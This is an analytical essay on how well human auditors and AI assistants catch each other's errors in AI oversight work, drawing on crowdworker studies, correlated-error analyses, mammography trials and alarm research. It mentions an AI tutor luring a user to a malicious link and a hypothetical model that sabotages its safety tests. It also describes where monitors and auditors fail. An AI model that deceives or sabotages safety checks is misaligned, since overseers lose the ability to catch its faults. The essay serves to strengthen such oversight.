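An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a case with no crossover. It tested assistance on the 122 items about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model got only 46 of them right (38%). Raters who saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, improved by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong. Their overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%.

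L is −5.3 here, so the formula gives no crossover between 0 and 1. The 5.3-point improvement on items the model got wrong could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2.2 to 12.7 points. But even a loss of 2.2 points would put the crossover at only 0.11 if G stayed at 17.4. Raters' accuracy on these items could not fall far, because it was only 19.3% without help. Some wrong suggestions may also have helped, because they were close to the right answer and easy to correct.

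Xu and colleagues also tried an early version of subtask delegation, which failed for the opposite reason. Raters did no better with it, even on items that GPT-5-mini got right alone. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to trick a user into clicking a malicious link. The model split the task of judging this conversation into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Committees got every deception item wrong with this kind of help. A more accurate model would not have solved the problem if it still generated the wrong questions. In the later study, Shi and colleagues had Gemini explain how each part related to the overall question.

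Rishub Jain led both studies and the fact-checking study with Gemini. He also works at a nonprofit that, according to Sampura Research's *Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, former Google DeepMind staff founded to pursue this line of research. A comparison from another group is therefore useful.

Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. Their results imply that G was about 5.5 points and L about 5.3, so the crossover is about 0.49 and the AI's advice raised accuracy by about 3 points. Both G and L were small because people mostly kept their own answers.

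### Limits of the calculation

The crossovers of 0.69 and 0.56 are rough estimates, and they don't show that one kind of help is better than the other. For budget reasons, Shi and colleagues tested the three candidate answers only with Sonnet and the subtasks only with Gemini, so either the model or the method could explain the difference.

The doubt about random assignment applies to these gains and losses too. All the unaided judgements on SafeAgent's 640 items came from just 11 people, and those on Diff-Aware came from 13, so a few unusually careful or careless raters could have changed these results noticeably.

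The raters were crowdworkers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and received $15 for a session of about an hour. Professional auditors might be better at recognising wrong advice, which would lower the crossover, but they would probably also be more accurate without help, which would raise it.

The calculation uses the model's standalone answer in place of the advice raters saw, but the two could differ. On FACTS and CulturalBench, which make up 39% of the items, the standalone models could search the web and the assistants could not. The assistant probably gave wrong advice on some FACTS items that are counted as having right advice, which would make G look smaller than it was.

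Finally, the formula assumes that people would react to a better or worse assistant as they did to this one, which may not be true. Jain and colleagues, for example, found that assistance stopped helping as their raters improved. The assumption is safest when the crossover is close to the reliability of the assistant in the study. Sonnet's accuracy of 65% is close to the calculated crossover of 69%. In the data from Berger and colleagues, however, the AI was right 77% of the time, so the crossover of 49% would apply to an assistant much less accurate than those most people in the study used.

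### Choosing between two answers

L would matter less if software could identify the items the model got wrong and leave those to people. Shi and colleagues tested this idea, which they call routing. People and the model answer each item separately, and a program chooses one of the two answers.

Unaided committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. A perfect router, which would choose the correct answer whenever either had it, would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

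Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, each a combination of a dataset, a measure of confidence, a way of adjusting that measure and a pairing of people with a model. They applied several routing rules to each, such as choosing the more confident side or using the people's answer when the model's confidence was low. They then kept only the rule that did best on the test items, which makes routing look better than it would be in practice. Even so, the configurations averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people and the model. The best combination of Sonnet and unaided people scored 68.0% across all the test items, one point more than Sonnet alone, but a perfect router would have scored 79.1%.

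The main difficulty was that confidence was a poor guide to who was right. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet are picked at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini, and 64% for the level of agreement within the human committees. One rule for Gemini always chose the model's answer, so it missed all 418 items on which people could have corrected the model.

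Routing did worst on the tasks closest to safety work. Shi and colleagues compared three routers, one based on how consistently each side answered and two that had a language model read the question and decide who should answer. On the datasets about unsafe robot tasks, deceptive messages and suspicious agents, all three routers missed the same 59% or so of the corrections that people could have made. On the other five datasets, they missed 3% to 4%.

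## What shared blind spots do to the crossover

An assistant that fails on the same cases as its user can correct fewer of the user's mistakes. Its agreement is also weaker evidence that the user is right. The model Berger and colleagues used to relate gains and losses to adoption rates leaves this out because it assumes that the assistant's errors are unrelated to the user's.

Error correlation measures how much two judges' errors overlap. It is 0 if they are wrong on the same cases only as often as chance would produce, 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases, and negative if they are wrong together less often than chance would produce.

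### Why errors coincide

Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping that one version would work when another failed. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together only once in a million uses. But *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the independence assumption has turned out to be untenable. Eckhardt and Lee had explained in the 1980s that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate tend to fail on the same ones.

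The same argument applies to two raters. Suppose three quarters of the cases are easy, and each rater gets 10% of those wrong. The other quarter are hard, and each rater gets half of those wrong. Both raters have an overall error rate of 20%, so if all cases were equally hard, they would both be wrong on 4%. Instead, they are both wrong on 7% (1% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones), even though neither influences the other. The correlation between their errors is about 0.19.

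Littlewood and Miller later allowed for versions built by different methods, which may tend to fail on different inputs. Such a pair can be as reliable as a pair whose failures are independent, or more reliable. A person and an AI system might be expected to differ in this way, and *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applied the argument to them. The chance that both miss a problem is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive if the cases that are hard for the person also tend to be hard for the machine.

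Language models also share people's errors because they learn from people's ratings of their answers as well as from human writing. Shi and colleagues point out that raters under time pressure make errors of judgement, which training then passes on to the model. If raters reward a wrong answer because it looks right, the model learns to give similar answers, and an assistant trained on those ratings is unlikely to warn the next rater that such an answer is wrong.

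These causes make people's mistakes overlap with the assistant's before anyone sees its advice. Copying then adds to the overlap, since a person who follows the assistant will make its mistakes. The overlap that exists beforehand limits how much the assistant can help. Copying can still improve accuracy, because people also copy right answers, but it makes them less useful as a check on the assistant.

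### The effect on accuracy

Let R be the share of cases on which only the assistant is right, and W the share on which only the person is right when working alone. If *a* is the assistant's accuracy and *h* is the person's, then:

R − W = *a* − *h*

This holds whatever the correlation, because the cases on which both are right count equally towards *a* and *h*. The sizes of R and W do depend on the correlation:

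R = *a*(1 − *h*) − C

W = *h*(1 − *a*) − C

C = correlation × √(*h*(1 − *h*) × *a*(1 − *a*))

C is the share of cases on which both are wrong, minus the share expected by chance. Correlation therefore lowers R and W by the same amount.

People gain accuracy when they adopt a right correction and lose it when they adopt a wrong one. If they keep their answer whenever the assistant agrees with it, the change in their accuracy is:

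change = R × rate of adopting right corrections − W × rate of adopting wrong ones

The assistant helps if the first rate divided by the second is greater than W ÷ R. The table gives this minimum for a person who is 80% accurate alone. It uses a correlation of 0.41, which Shi and colleagues measured between people and models.

| Assistant's accuracy | Error correlation | Only the assistant right (R) | Only the person right (W) | Minimum ratio (W ÷ R) |
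|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 14.0% | 24.0% | 1.7 |
| 70% | 0.41 | 6.5% | 16.5% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0 | 18.0% | 8.0% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 13.1% | 3.1% | 0.24 |

With the 70% assistant, shared blind spots make right corrections scarce while wrong ones remain fairly common, so the user must adopt right corrections at 2.5 times the rate of wrong ones to break even. The adoption rates from Berger and colleagues are 34% for right corrections and 20% for wrong ones, a ratio of 1.7. At those rates, the assistant would make almost no difference to the user's accuracy if its errors were independent of the user's, and would lower it by about 1.1 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.41.

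With the 90% assistant, the minimum ratio falls, and the user could adopt wrong corrections four times as readily as right ones and still come out ahead. The benefit shrinks from 4.5 points to 3.8 at the same adoption rates, because there are fewer mistakes for the assistant to correct. The share of cases on which the user could catch the assistant's mistakes shrinks more, from 8% to 3%. A strong assistant that shares its user's blind spots is therefore still worth having, but the user is a much weaker safeguard against its mistakes.

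With the adoption rates held at 34% and 20%, the crossover for the 80% accurate person rises from 0.70 with independent errors to about 0.75 at a correlation of 0.41. For a person who is 60% accurate alone, it rises from 0.47 to 0.52. As the overlap approaches its maximum, the crossover approaches the person's own accuracy, because an assistant that is right only where its user is already right can't correct any of the user's errors. For people who adopt wrong corrections more readily than right ones, the crossover starts above their own accuracy and falls towards it as the correlation increases.

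The raters in the study by Shi and colleagues include both sorts. W ÷ R was 0.82 for unaided committees and Sonnet, and 0.93 for committees and Gemini. Based on the shares of the possible gain and loss given earlier, the ratio of the raters' adoption rates was 0.70 with Sonnet's candidate answers, which is below 0.82, so they did worse. With Gemini's subtasks it was about 1.3, which is above 0.93, so they did better. Correlated errors had little effect on which assistant helped, because people and models were about equally accurate, but they made both effects smaller. If errors had been independent and the adoption rates the same, the loss from Sonnet's answers would have been about 2.0 points instead of 0.8, and the gain from Gemini's help about 3.1 instead of 2.0.

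These calculations assume fixed adoption rates, but the rates may vary. A person who finds a case confusing may be especially bad at telling a right correction from a wrong one.

Correlated errors also limit synergy. Shi and colleagues give two conditions for synergy, citing *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2022) among their sources: the person and the AI must make some of their errors on different cases, and there must be a way of combining their answers that exploits the difference. Any method of choosing between the two answers can improve on the more accurate of the pair by at most the smaller of R and W. If the person is right on 80% of cases and the assistant on 70%, a method that always picks a right answer when either has one would be right on 94% of cases with independent errors, but on only 86.5% at a correlation of 0.41.

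### False confidence

When an assistant confirms a person's mistake, the person may act on it with more confidence or stop checking. The calculation so far leaves out this harm. It counts cases where both are wrong as harmless, because the person would have been wrong anyway.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 experiments contain a hidden flaw, and that a checker misses 30% of the flaws and clears 90% of the sound experiments. The table shows the experiments that pass one check and those that pass two.

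| | Flawed experiments cleared | Sound experiments cleared | Risk of a flaw after clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| Two checkers, independent errors | 9 | 729 | 1.2% |
| Two checkers, error correlation 0.6 | about 22 | about 778 | 2.7% |

A researcher who gets clearance from both a colleague and an assistant, and assumes their errors are independent, will estimate the risk at 1.2%. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the true risk is more than twice that, and the second check has removed only a quarter of the risk left after the first.

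The number of flaws that both checkers miss comes from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, then:

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + correlation × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here it gives 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21, or about 22%. The share of flaws that both checkers miss can never exceed the lower of their two miss rates. For example, if one checker misses 10% of flaws and the other misses 5%, they will both miss 0.5% if their misses are independent, but could both miss as many as 5%.

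Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether fixed claims were true. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. In some conditions, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite (for example, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger) and asked about each separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the method misses the error, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones. The method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset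 and how the answers were read. It is least useful with models that rarely contradict themselves, which are also the ones people are most likely to trust.

### How much people's errors overlap with models'

Shi and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. People were therefore the better partner for either model, even though they were slightly less accurate than both. On seven of the eight datasets, unaided committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. Picking the correct answer whenever either model gave it would have yielded 74.9% accuracy on the test items, compared with at least 78.1% when picking between a model and a committee.

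The overlap differed between tasks. The accuracies that Shi and colleagues published for Sonnet and unaided committees imply these correlations:

| Task | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| Should a household robot refuse this task? | 0.56 |
| Cultural knowledge | 0.42 |
| Is this AI's message deceptive? | 0.41 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 0.37 |
| Factual questions that call for a web search | 0.33 |
| Which of two AI replies did a user prefer? | 0.18 |
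| Is this agent's behaviour suspicious? | 0.13 |
| Bias and fairness | −0.06 |

The last two rows are rough because they rest on only 106 and 58 items. Still, the correlations vary enough that one from one kind of safety work is a poor guide to the correlation in another.

Even where the overlap is large, the errors that people and the assistant don't share can follow a pattern. On robot tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. On reports about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest messages deceptive that people judged correctly, and the reverse happened on two. But Sonnet caught four deceptive messages that people missed. An auditor can use differences like these, but not a single correlation, to judge when to overrule the assistant.

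The published shares imply that seeing Sonnet's candidate answers raised the correlation between committees' errors and Sonnet's from 0.39, when the committees worked alone, to 0.62. For Gemini and its subtasks, the correlation rose from about 0.41 to 0.68. Only Gemini improved accuracy, and it had the higher correlation with assistance, so a rise in correlation isn't in itself a sign of harm.

The cost appears when someone relies on the committee to catch the model's mistakes. Unaided committees were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, and committees that had seen its answers on about 7.1%. With Gemini, the share fell from 13.2% to about 8.0%. Once people had seen a model's answers, their errors overlapped with its errors about as much as another model's would. (As before, random assignment of raters is uncertain, so part of the change may reflect who took part.)

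Raters who see the same advice may also judge more alike, which reduces the benefit of voting. On cultural questions, committees were 10.8 points more accurate than single raters without help. That advantage fell to 4.7 points with Sonnet's answers and 3.9 with Gemini's subtasks.

Assistance can also cause errors that are not copies of the assistant's own. One question asked for a Danish film director whose year of birth had to fit two clues. Gemini answered correctly on its own, but the three raters saw only its answers to parts of the question. Each rater built on a different partial answer and arrived at a different wrong director.

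### Several assistants, few independent votes

Asking several assistants may not get an auditor around one assistant's blind spots, because the others can share them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Each model was right on about two thirds to three quarters of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

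Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. For *k* judges, it is:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average error correlation)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. The same formula gives 1.4 votes for Sonnet and an unaided committee in the study by Shi and colleagues, and 1.2 votes for Sonnet and a committee that has seen its answers.

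All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong together, so unanimity was weaker evidence than it seemed. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

Difficulty explained little of the shortfall. When Kohli allowed for how much the 100 people disagreed about each item, the shortfall shrank by only 7%, and finer sorting still left at least two thirds of it unexplained on every dataset. This measure of difficulty misses items that are hard for models but easy for people. The models also seemed to share a habit of wrongly answering "contradiction". That answer made up just over half of the errors on the items that all nine got wrong, though it was the right answer to only about one item in six. Panels of people were roughly twice as independent as the models, but Kohli estimated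 this by drawing ten answers at random from the 100 for each item, not by following the same people from item to item.

The pattern recurs in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors in forecasting events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Those correlations are based on the size and direction of forecast errors, so they can't be compared with correlations between right and wrong answers.

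Choosing assistants from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A checker that differs more may also be less accurate, and the accuracy of the two checkers mattered at least as much as their correlation.

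The overlap may be growing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable. Its measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of yes-or-no questions. The measure also accounts for whether models give the same wrong answer and how much probability they put on it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. In that study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated connection between them.

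Some of this convergence could come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong and two good models both give the true answer, they appear to share an error. These studies also compare models only with each other, so they don't show whether models' errors are becoming more like people's, which is what matters for the crossover.

Auditors also have to worry about similarity between the assistant and the model under examination. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 51%. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy. An assistant that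 resembles the model it is checking is therefore likely to miss some of that model's mistakes, however accurate it is on other material.

### What happened to readers of mammograms

Breast cancer screening provides the most detailed evidence on how people perform with an aid when the same cases are hard for both. Readers examine mammograms, which are breast X-rays, and decide whether to recall the patient for further tests. In a British trial, 50 radiologists, radiographers and breast clinicians each read 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once alone and once with a tool that marked suspicious areas. On average, the tool made no significant difference to the share of cancers that readers found.

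Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data and found that that average combined two opposite effects. They sorted the cancers by how many readers had missed them when working alone, and the readers by how well they told cancers from healthy cases, measured as hit rate minus false-alarm rate.

| Share of cancers found | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
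|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 82% | 27% |
| 44 less discriminating readers, unaided | 90% | 29% |
| 6 most discriminating readers, unaided | 92% | 40% |

The cancers that were hard for people were hard for the tool too. When shown the tool's marks, the 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six best readers, also shown the marks, found 14.5 points fewer of the harder cancers (3.4 to 25.7). That would mean they found about 26% of the harder cancers, close to the tool's 27%.

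The tool was also less accurate than its users on the easier cancers, yet it helped there, probably because readers miss easy cancers through lapses of attention and the tool misses different ones. On hard cancers, the tool usually did not mark the right spot, and readers who were already in doubt may have taken the missing mark as a sign that nothing was there.

The finding about the best readers needs caution because there were only six of them, and Povyakalo and colleagues drew the dividing lines after looking at the results. They also identified the best readers partly from the same unaided readings that they compared with the aided ones, so some of the decline could be due to good luck that didn't repeat. They think this had little effect, because a reader's overall score was only weakly related to the share of cancers that reader found.

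Another pair of experiments supports the same conclusion. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 cases with 30 cancers. The tool had failed to mark 20 of the cancers correctly. The researchers chose cases that looked like those in the trial so that readers would not notice how often the tool was failing. Twenty readers who saw the tool's output found only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply very hard, the researchers showed them without the output to 19 other readers, who found significantly more cancers. The difference was greatest for the cancers that the tool had missed. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. However, *The message matters*, a later paper on the same kind of aid, cites further experiments in which people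 missed more cancers with a failing aid than with none.

These results affect which improvements to an assistant are worth making. Strigini and colleagues give an example, with invented but realistic numbers, of a tool that marks cancers for human readers. In it, 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. The tool misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. Readers miss 14% of the easy cancers that the tool marks and 18% of those it doesn't, so its failures on easy cancers make little difference. They miss 40% of the difficult cancers that the tool marks and 90% of those it doesn't. Overall, readers miss 18.9% of cancers.

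If the developers cut the tool's misses on easy cancers to a tenth, it marks 95.3% of all cancers, up from 89.6%, but readers still miss 18.7%. If they instead cut its misses on difficult cancers to a tenth, the tool marks 93.3% and readers miss 17.1%. The less accurate of the two improved tools helps its users about eight times as much because it is better on the cases where they need help.

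## Misses against false alarms

The mammogram tool did the most harm on cancers it failed to mark. Some readers seem to have taken the missing mark as reassurance. A tool that marked too many healthy areas would have given readers more to examine and less reason to take each mark seriously.

Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. An auditor complies with an assistant by following up on the transcripts it flags and relies on it by not reading the rest.

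Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that a rational user's compliance should depend only on flag precision, and their reliance only on the share of unflagged cases that really are fine (the negative predictive value). In the earlier example with 1,000 transcripts, only 15.5% of the flags were true, but 882 of the 884 unflagged transcripts (99.8%) were good. A rational auditor would doubt each of that assistant's flags but still trust that an unflagged transcript was good. In experiments, people often fail to keep compliance and reliance separate.

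### Experiments with both kinds of error

Six of the nine negative results in the FAA's reanalysis came from a 2006 study of unmanned aircraft by Dixon and Wickens. Participants steered a simulated aircraft, searched for targets and watched four gauges for system failures, with an alert to help them with the gauges. One version of the alert tended to give false alarms and another tended to miss failures, but both were right about two thirds of the time. According to Rein and colleagues, the false-alarm-prone version lowered performance by 0.42 and 0.78 standard deviations in two comparisons, and the miss-prone version by 0.43 and 0.68. The harm was about equal, but Schuler notes that false alarms hurt people's monitoring of the gauges, while misses hurt their other tasks.

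Because each participant in that study encountered only a few errors, Dixon and colleagues designed a follow-up with far more. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred when its value left a permitted range. The range changed every 30 seconds, and half of the 80 trials contained a failure. One group had no aid, and one had a perfect aid. The other two had aids that were 60% reliable, one producing only misses and the other only false alarms.

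| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures the aid caught, of 40 | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms in 40 normal trials | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| People's sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| People's response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

The group with false alarms was significantly worse at detecting failures than the unaided group and took more than twice as long to respond. The group with misses did not differ significantly from the unaided group on either measure. In the FAA's reanalysis, the effects were −2.23 and −2.37 for the false-alarm-prone aid, and −1.01 and +0.37 for the miss-prone one.

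Those effect sizes need some correction, although the false alarms still did clearly more harm than the misses. The test statistics in the original technical report imply about −1.6 and −1.7 for the false-alarm-prone aid, and −0.7 for the miss-prone aid's effect on detection. Rein and colleagues estimated the +0.37 from incomplete data. It is not good evidence of a benefit, because the miss-prone group was slightly worse than the unaided group in both detection and speed.

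False alarms also did harm when the aid was silent, though a rational user would have been unaffected. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have safely ignored the gauge until an alert came. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking in the seconds before any alert or failure, and this group's tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two. These users were apparently still checking the gauge, so false alarms had weakened their reliance on the aid's silence as well as their compliance with its alerts.

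Misses had a narrower effect. When the miss-prone aid sounded an alarm, its users responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as people with a perfect aid. They had learned not to trust its silence, and they overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed, whereas users of the other aid wrongly went along with 35% of its false alarms. But they had to monitor constantly to catch the misses. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* reports that people using a miss-prone alarm that was about 69% reliable also had to attend more closely. They did better on the monitoring task with the alarm than without it, but relatively worse on another task.

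People may notice false alarms more easily than misses, which would help explain why false alarms have a wider effect. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this by making the two equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each image and the correct answer after it. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. The group whose red cues were right 75% of the time gave the green cues no weight, but the group whose red cues were right 95% of the time did use them. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no significant effect on how people responded to red ones. Visibility therefore can't be the whole explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of trust makes them stop relying on an all-clear.

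Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite result on performance in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. In both of their experiments, the alert was 75% reliable, with 20 errors among 80 aircraft. In the first, it made ten misses and ten false alarms. In the second, with 12 other student pilots, it made four misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots whose alert gave more false alarms had a sensitivity of 3.38, compared with 1.89 for those with the even mix, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. Wickens and Colcombe say they can't fully explain so large an improvement in detection. They also had no unaided group, so the experiments show which mix of errors was better but not whether either alert helped.

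Later experiments in a simulated chemical plant also found people more sensitive to misses. Gérard and Manzey (2010), whose study Schuler summarises, varied how often faults occurred, so that between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true and between 41% and 98% of the silences were right. A few misses were enough to make people rely much less on silence, but they complied less with alarms only after the share of true alarms had fallen a long way. In Schuler's own pooled analysis, people checked more often as either alarms or silences became less reliable. The increase was steeper for silences, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

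### Being able to check

The experiments differ in how easily people could check whether an alarm was true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) varied this directly in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. Their participants did arithmetic while also using an alarm to help decide whether to rework containers of a chemical product. The alarm caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones.

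In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 people for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms. This "cry-wolf" effect was partly rational here. Ignoring every alarm gives the most right answers when most alarms are false, checking is impossible, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Another 16 people responded to some alarms and ignored others, which gave them fewer right answers on average, and the remaining three responded to nearly all.

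In the second experiment, 80 new participants could open an image that showed the container's true state. Opening it took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, people checked nearly all of them and made the right decision after 98% of them. When 90% of alarms were true, people often accepted them without checking and made the right decision after only 87% of them.

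The checking reduced how much other work participants did. Those for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true completed about 61 arithmetic orders in a block of trials, compared with 75 for those in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues noticed that people tolerated a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm but not a 10% risk of ignoring a true one, although the payment scheme penalised both equally. When the share of correct silences fell from 98% to 93%, people checked the silences far more often.

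People's responses to alarms changed little when each check took 14 seconds instead of eight, but they began to ignore alarms again when they were given a third task. An auditor who can open a flagged transcript is therefore unlikely to dismiss flags just because most are false, but may start to do so when the queue grows too long or other work is waiting.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how extreme the aids were. Dixon and colleagues compared an aid that made only false alarms with one that made only misses. The first sounded in 72 of 80 trials, and 44% of its alarms were false. Wickens and Colcombe used an aid that replaced some misses with false alarms. It sounded for 58 of 80 aircraft, and 28% of its alarms were false. A moderate shift towards false alarms can help even if a complete shift does harm. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result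 to rare events, where well over half of the alarms may be false.

Delay also had different consequences. Dixon and colleagues asked people to report failures as quickly as possible, so double-checking an alarm counted against them. In the cockpit task, a pilot who waited could see more clearly where the other aircraft was going, which Wickens and Colcombe think explains part of the gain in accuracy.

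Most auditing resembles the cockpit task in this respect, since a transcript is no harder to judge an hour later. A false alarm therefore takes up a known amount of the auditor's reading time. The auditor may never notice a miss, because the transcript stays unread. An assistant that flags generously is therefore better, as long as the auditor has enough time to read the flagged transcripts properly.

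### When to flag

That point depends on what the two errors cost. Suppose that the evidence gives a transcript a probability *p* of being bad. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the assistant should flag anything with at least a 10% chance of being bad.

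The base rate, *b*, matters because it is the probability before the assistant has looked at anything. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies the odds that a transcript is bad by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such evidence appears in bad transcripts than in good ones. The assistant should flag when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *b*) ÷ *b*) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

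The first factor, the ratio of good transcripts to bad ones, is 49 when 2% of transcripts are bad and 1.5 when 40% are. Developers who tune an assistant on a test set with 40% bad transcripts, then use it where 2% are bad, therefore need to raise the required likelihood ratio about 33-fold. If they don't, they will get far more false alarms than the relative harm of misses and false alarms justifies.

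A false alarm mainly wastes an auditor's reading time. Suppose each of the 1,000 transcripts takes ten minutes to read, and the auditor can always tell from reading one whether it is bad.

| | Transcripts | Bad ones | Reading time | Time per bad one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 167 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Flagged | 116 | 18 | 19 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Not flagged | 884 | 2 | 147 hours | 74 hours |

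Reading a group is worthwhile if finding a bad transcript is worth more than the time in the last column. If it is worth five hours of the auditor's time, reading the flags is well worthwhile but reading everything is not. If it is worth 20 hours, an auditor without the assistant should read all 1,000. An auditor with the assistant should stop after the flags, because reading the rest would take 147 hours and find only two more bad transcripts, worth 40 hours.

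The answer changes if finding a single bad transcript is worth 100 hours, for example because it could reveal that a model sabotages its safety tests. Stopping after the flagged transcripts would then save 147 hours but lose discoveries worth 200 hours, so the auditor would do better to read everything, even though the assistant is 90% reliable. The assistant can still help by choosing the reading order, as long as the auditor doesn't stop just because the remaining transcripts are unflagged.

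Real auditors also overlook some bad transcripts. One who catches 95% of the bad transcripts they read would find 19 by reading everything and about 17 by reading only the flagged transcripts, if their errors were independent of the assistant's. If the assistant also missed the one the auditor would overlook, the auditor would find 18 by reading only the flagged transcripts. Shared blind spots mean that skipping unflagged transcripts causes fewer additional misses, but only because the auditor would have missed some of those problems anyway.

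### Checking what the assistant left unflagged

An auditor who reads only flagged transcripts can learn what share of the flags are correct, but not what share of the bad transcripts the assistant flagged, because the flags look the same whether it missed two or 20. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts lets the auditor estimate the misses, but if problems are rare, the sample must be large.

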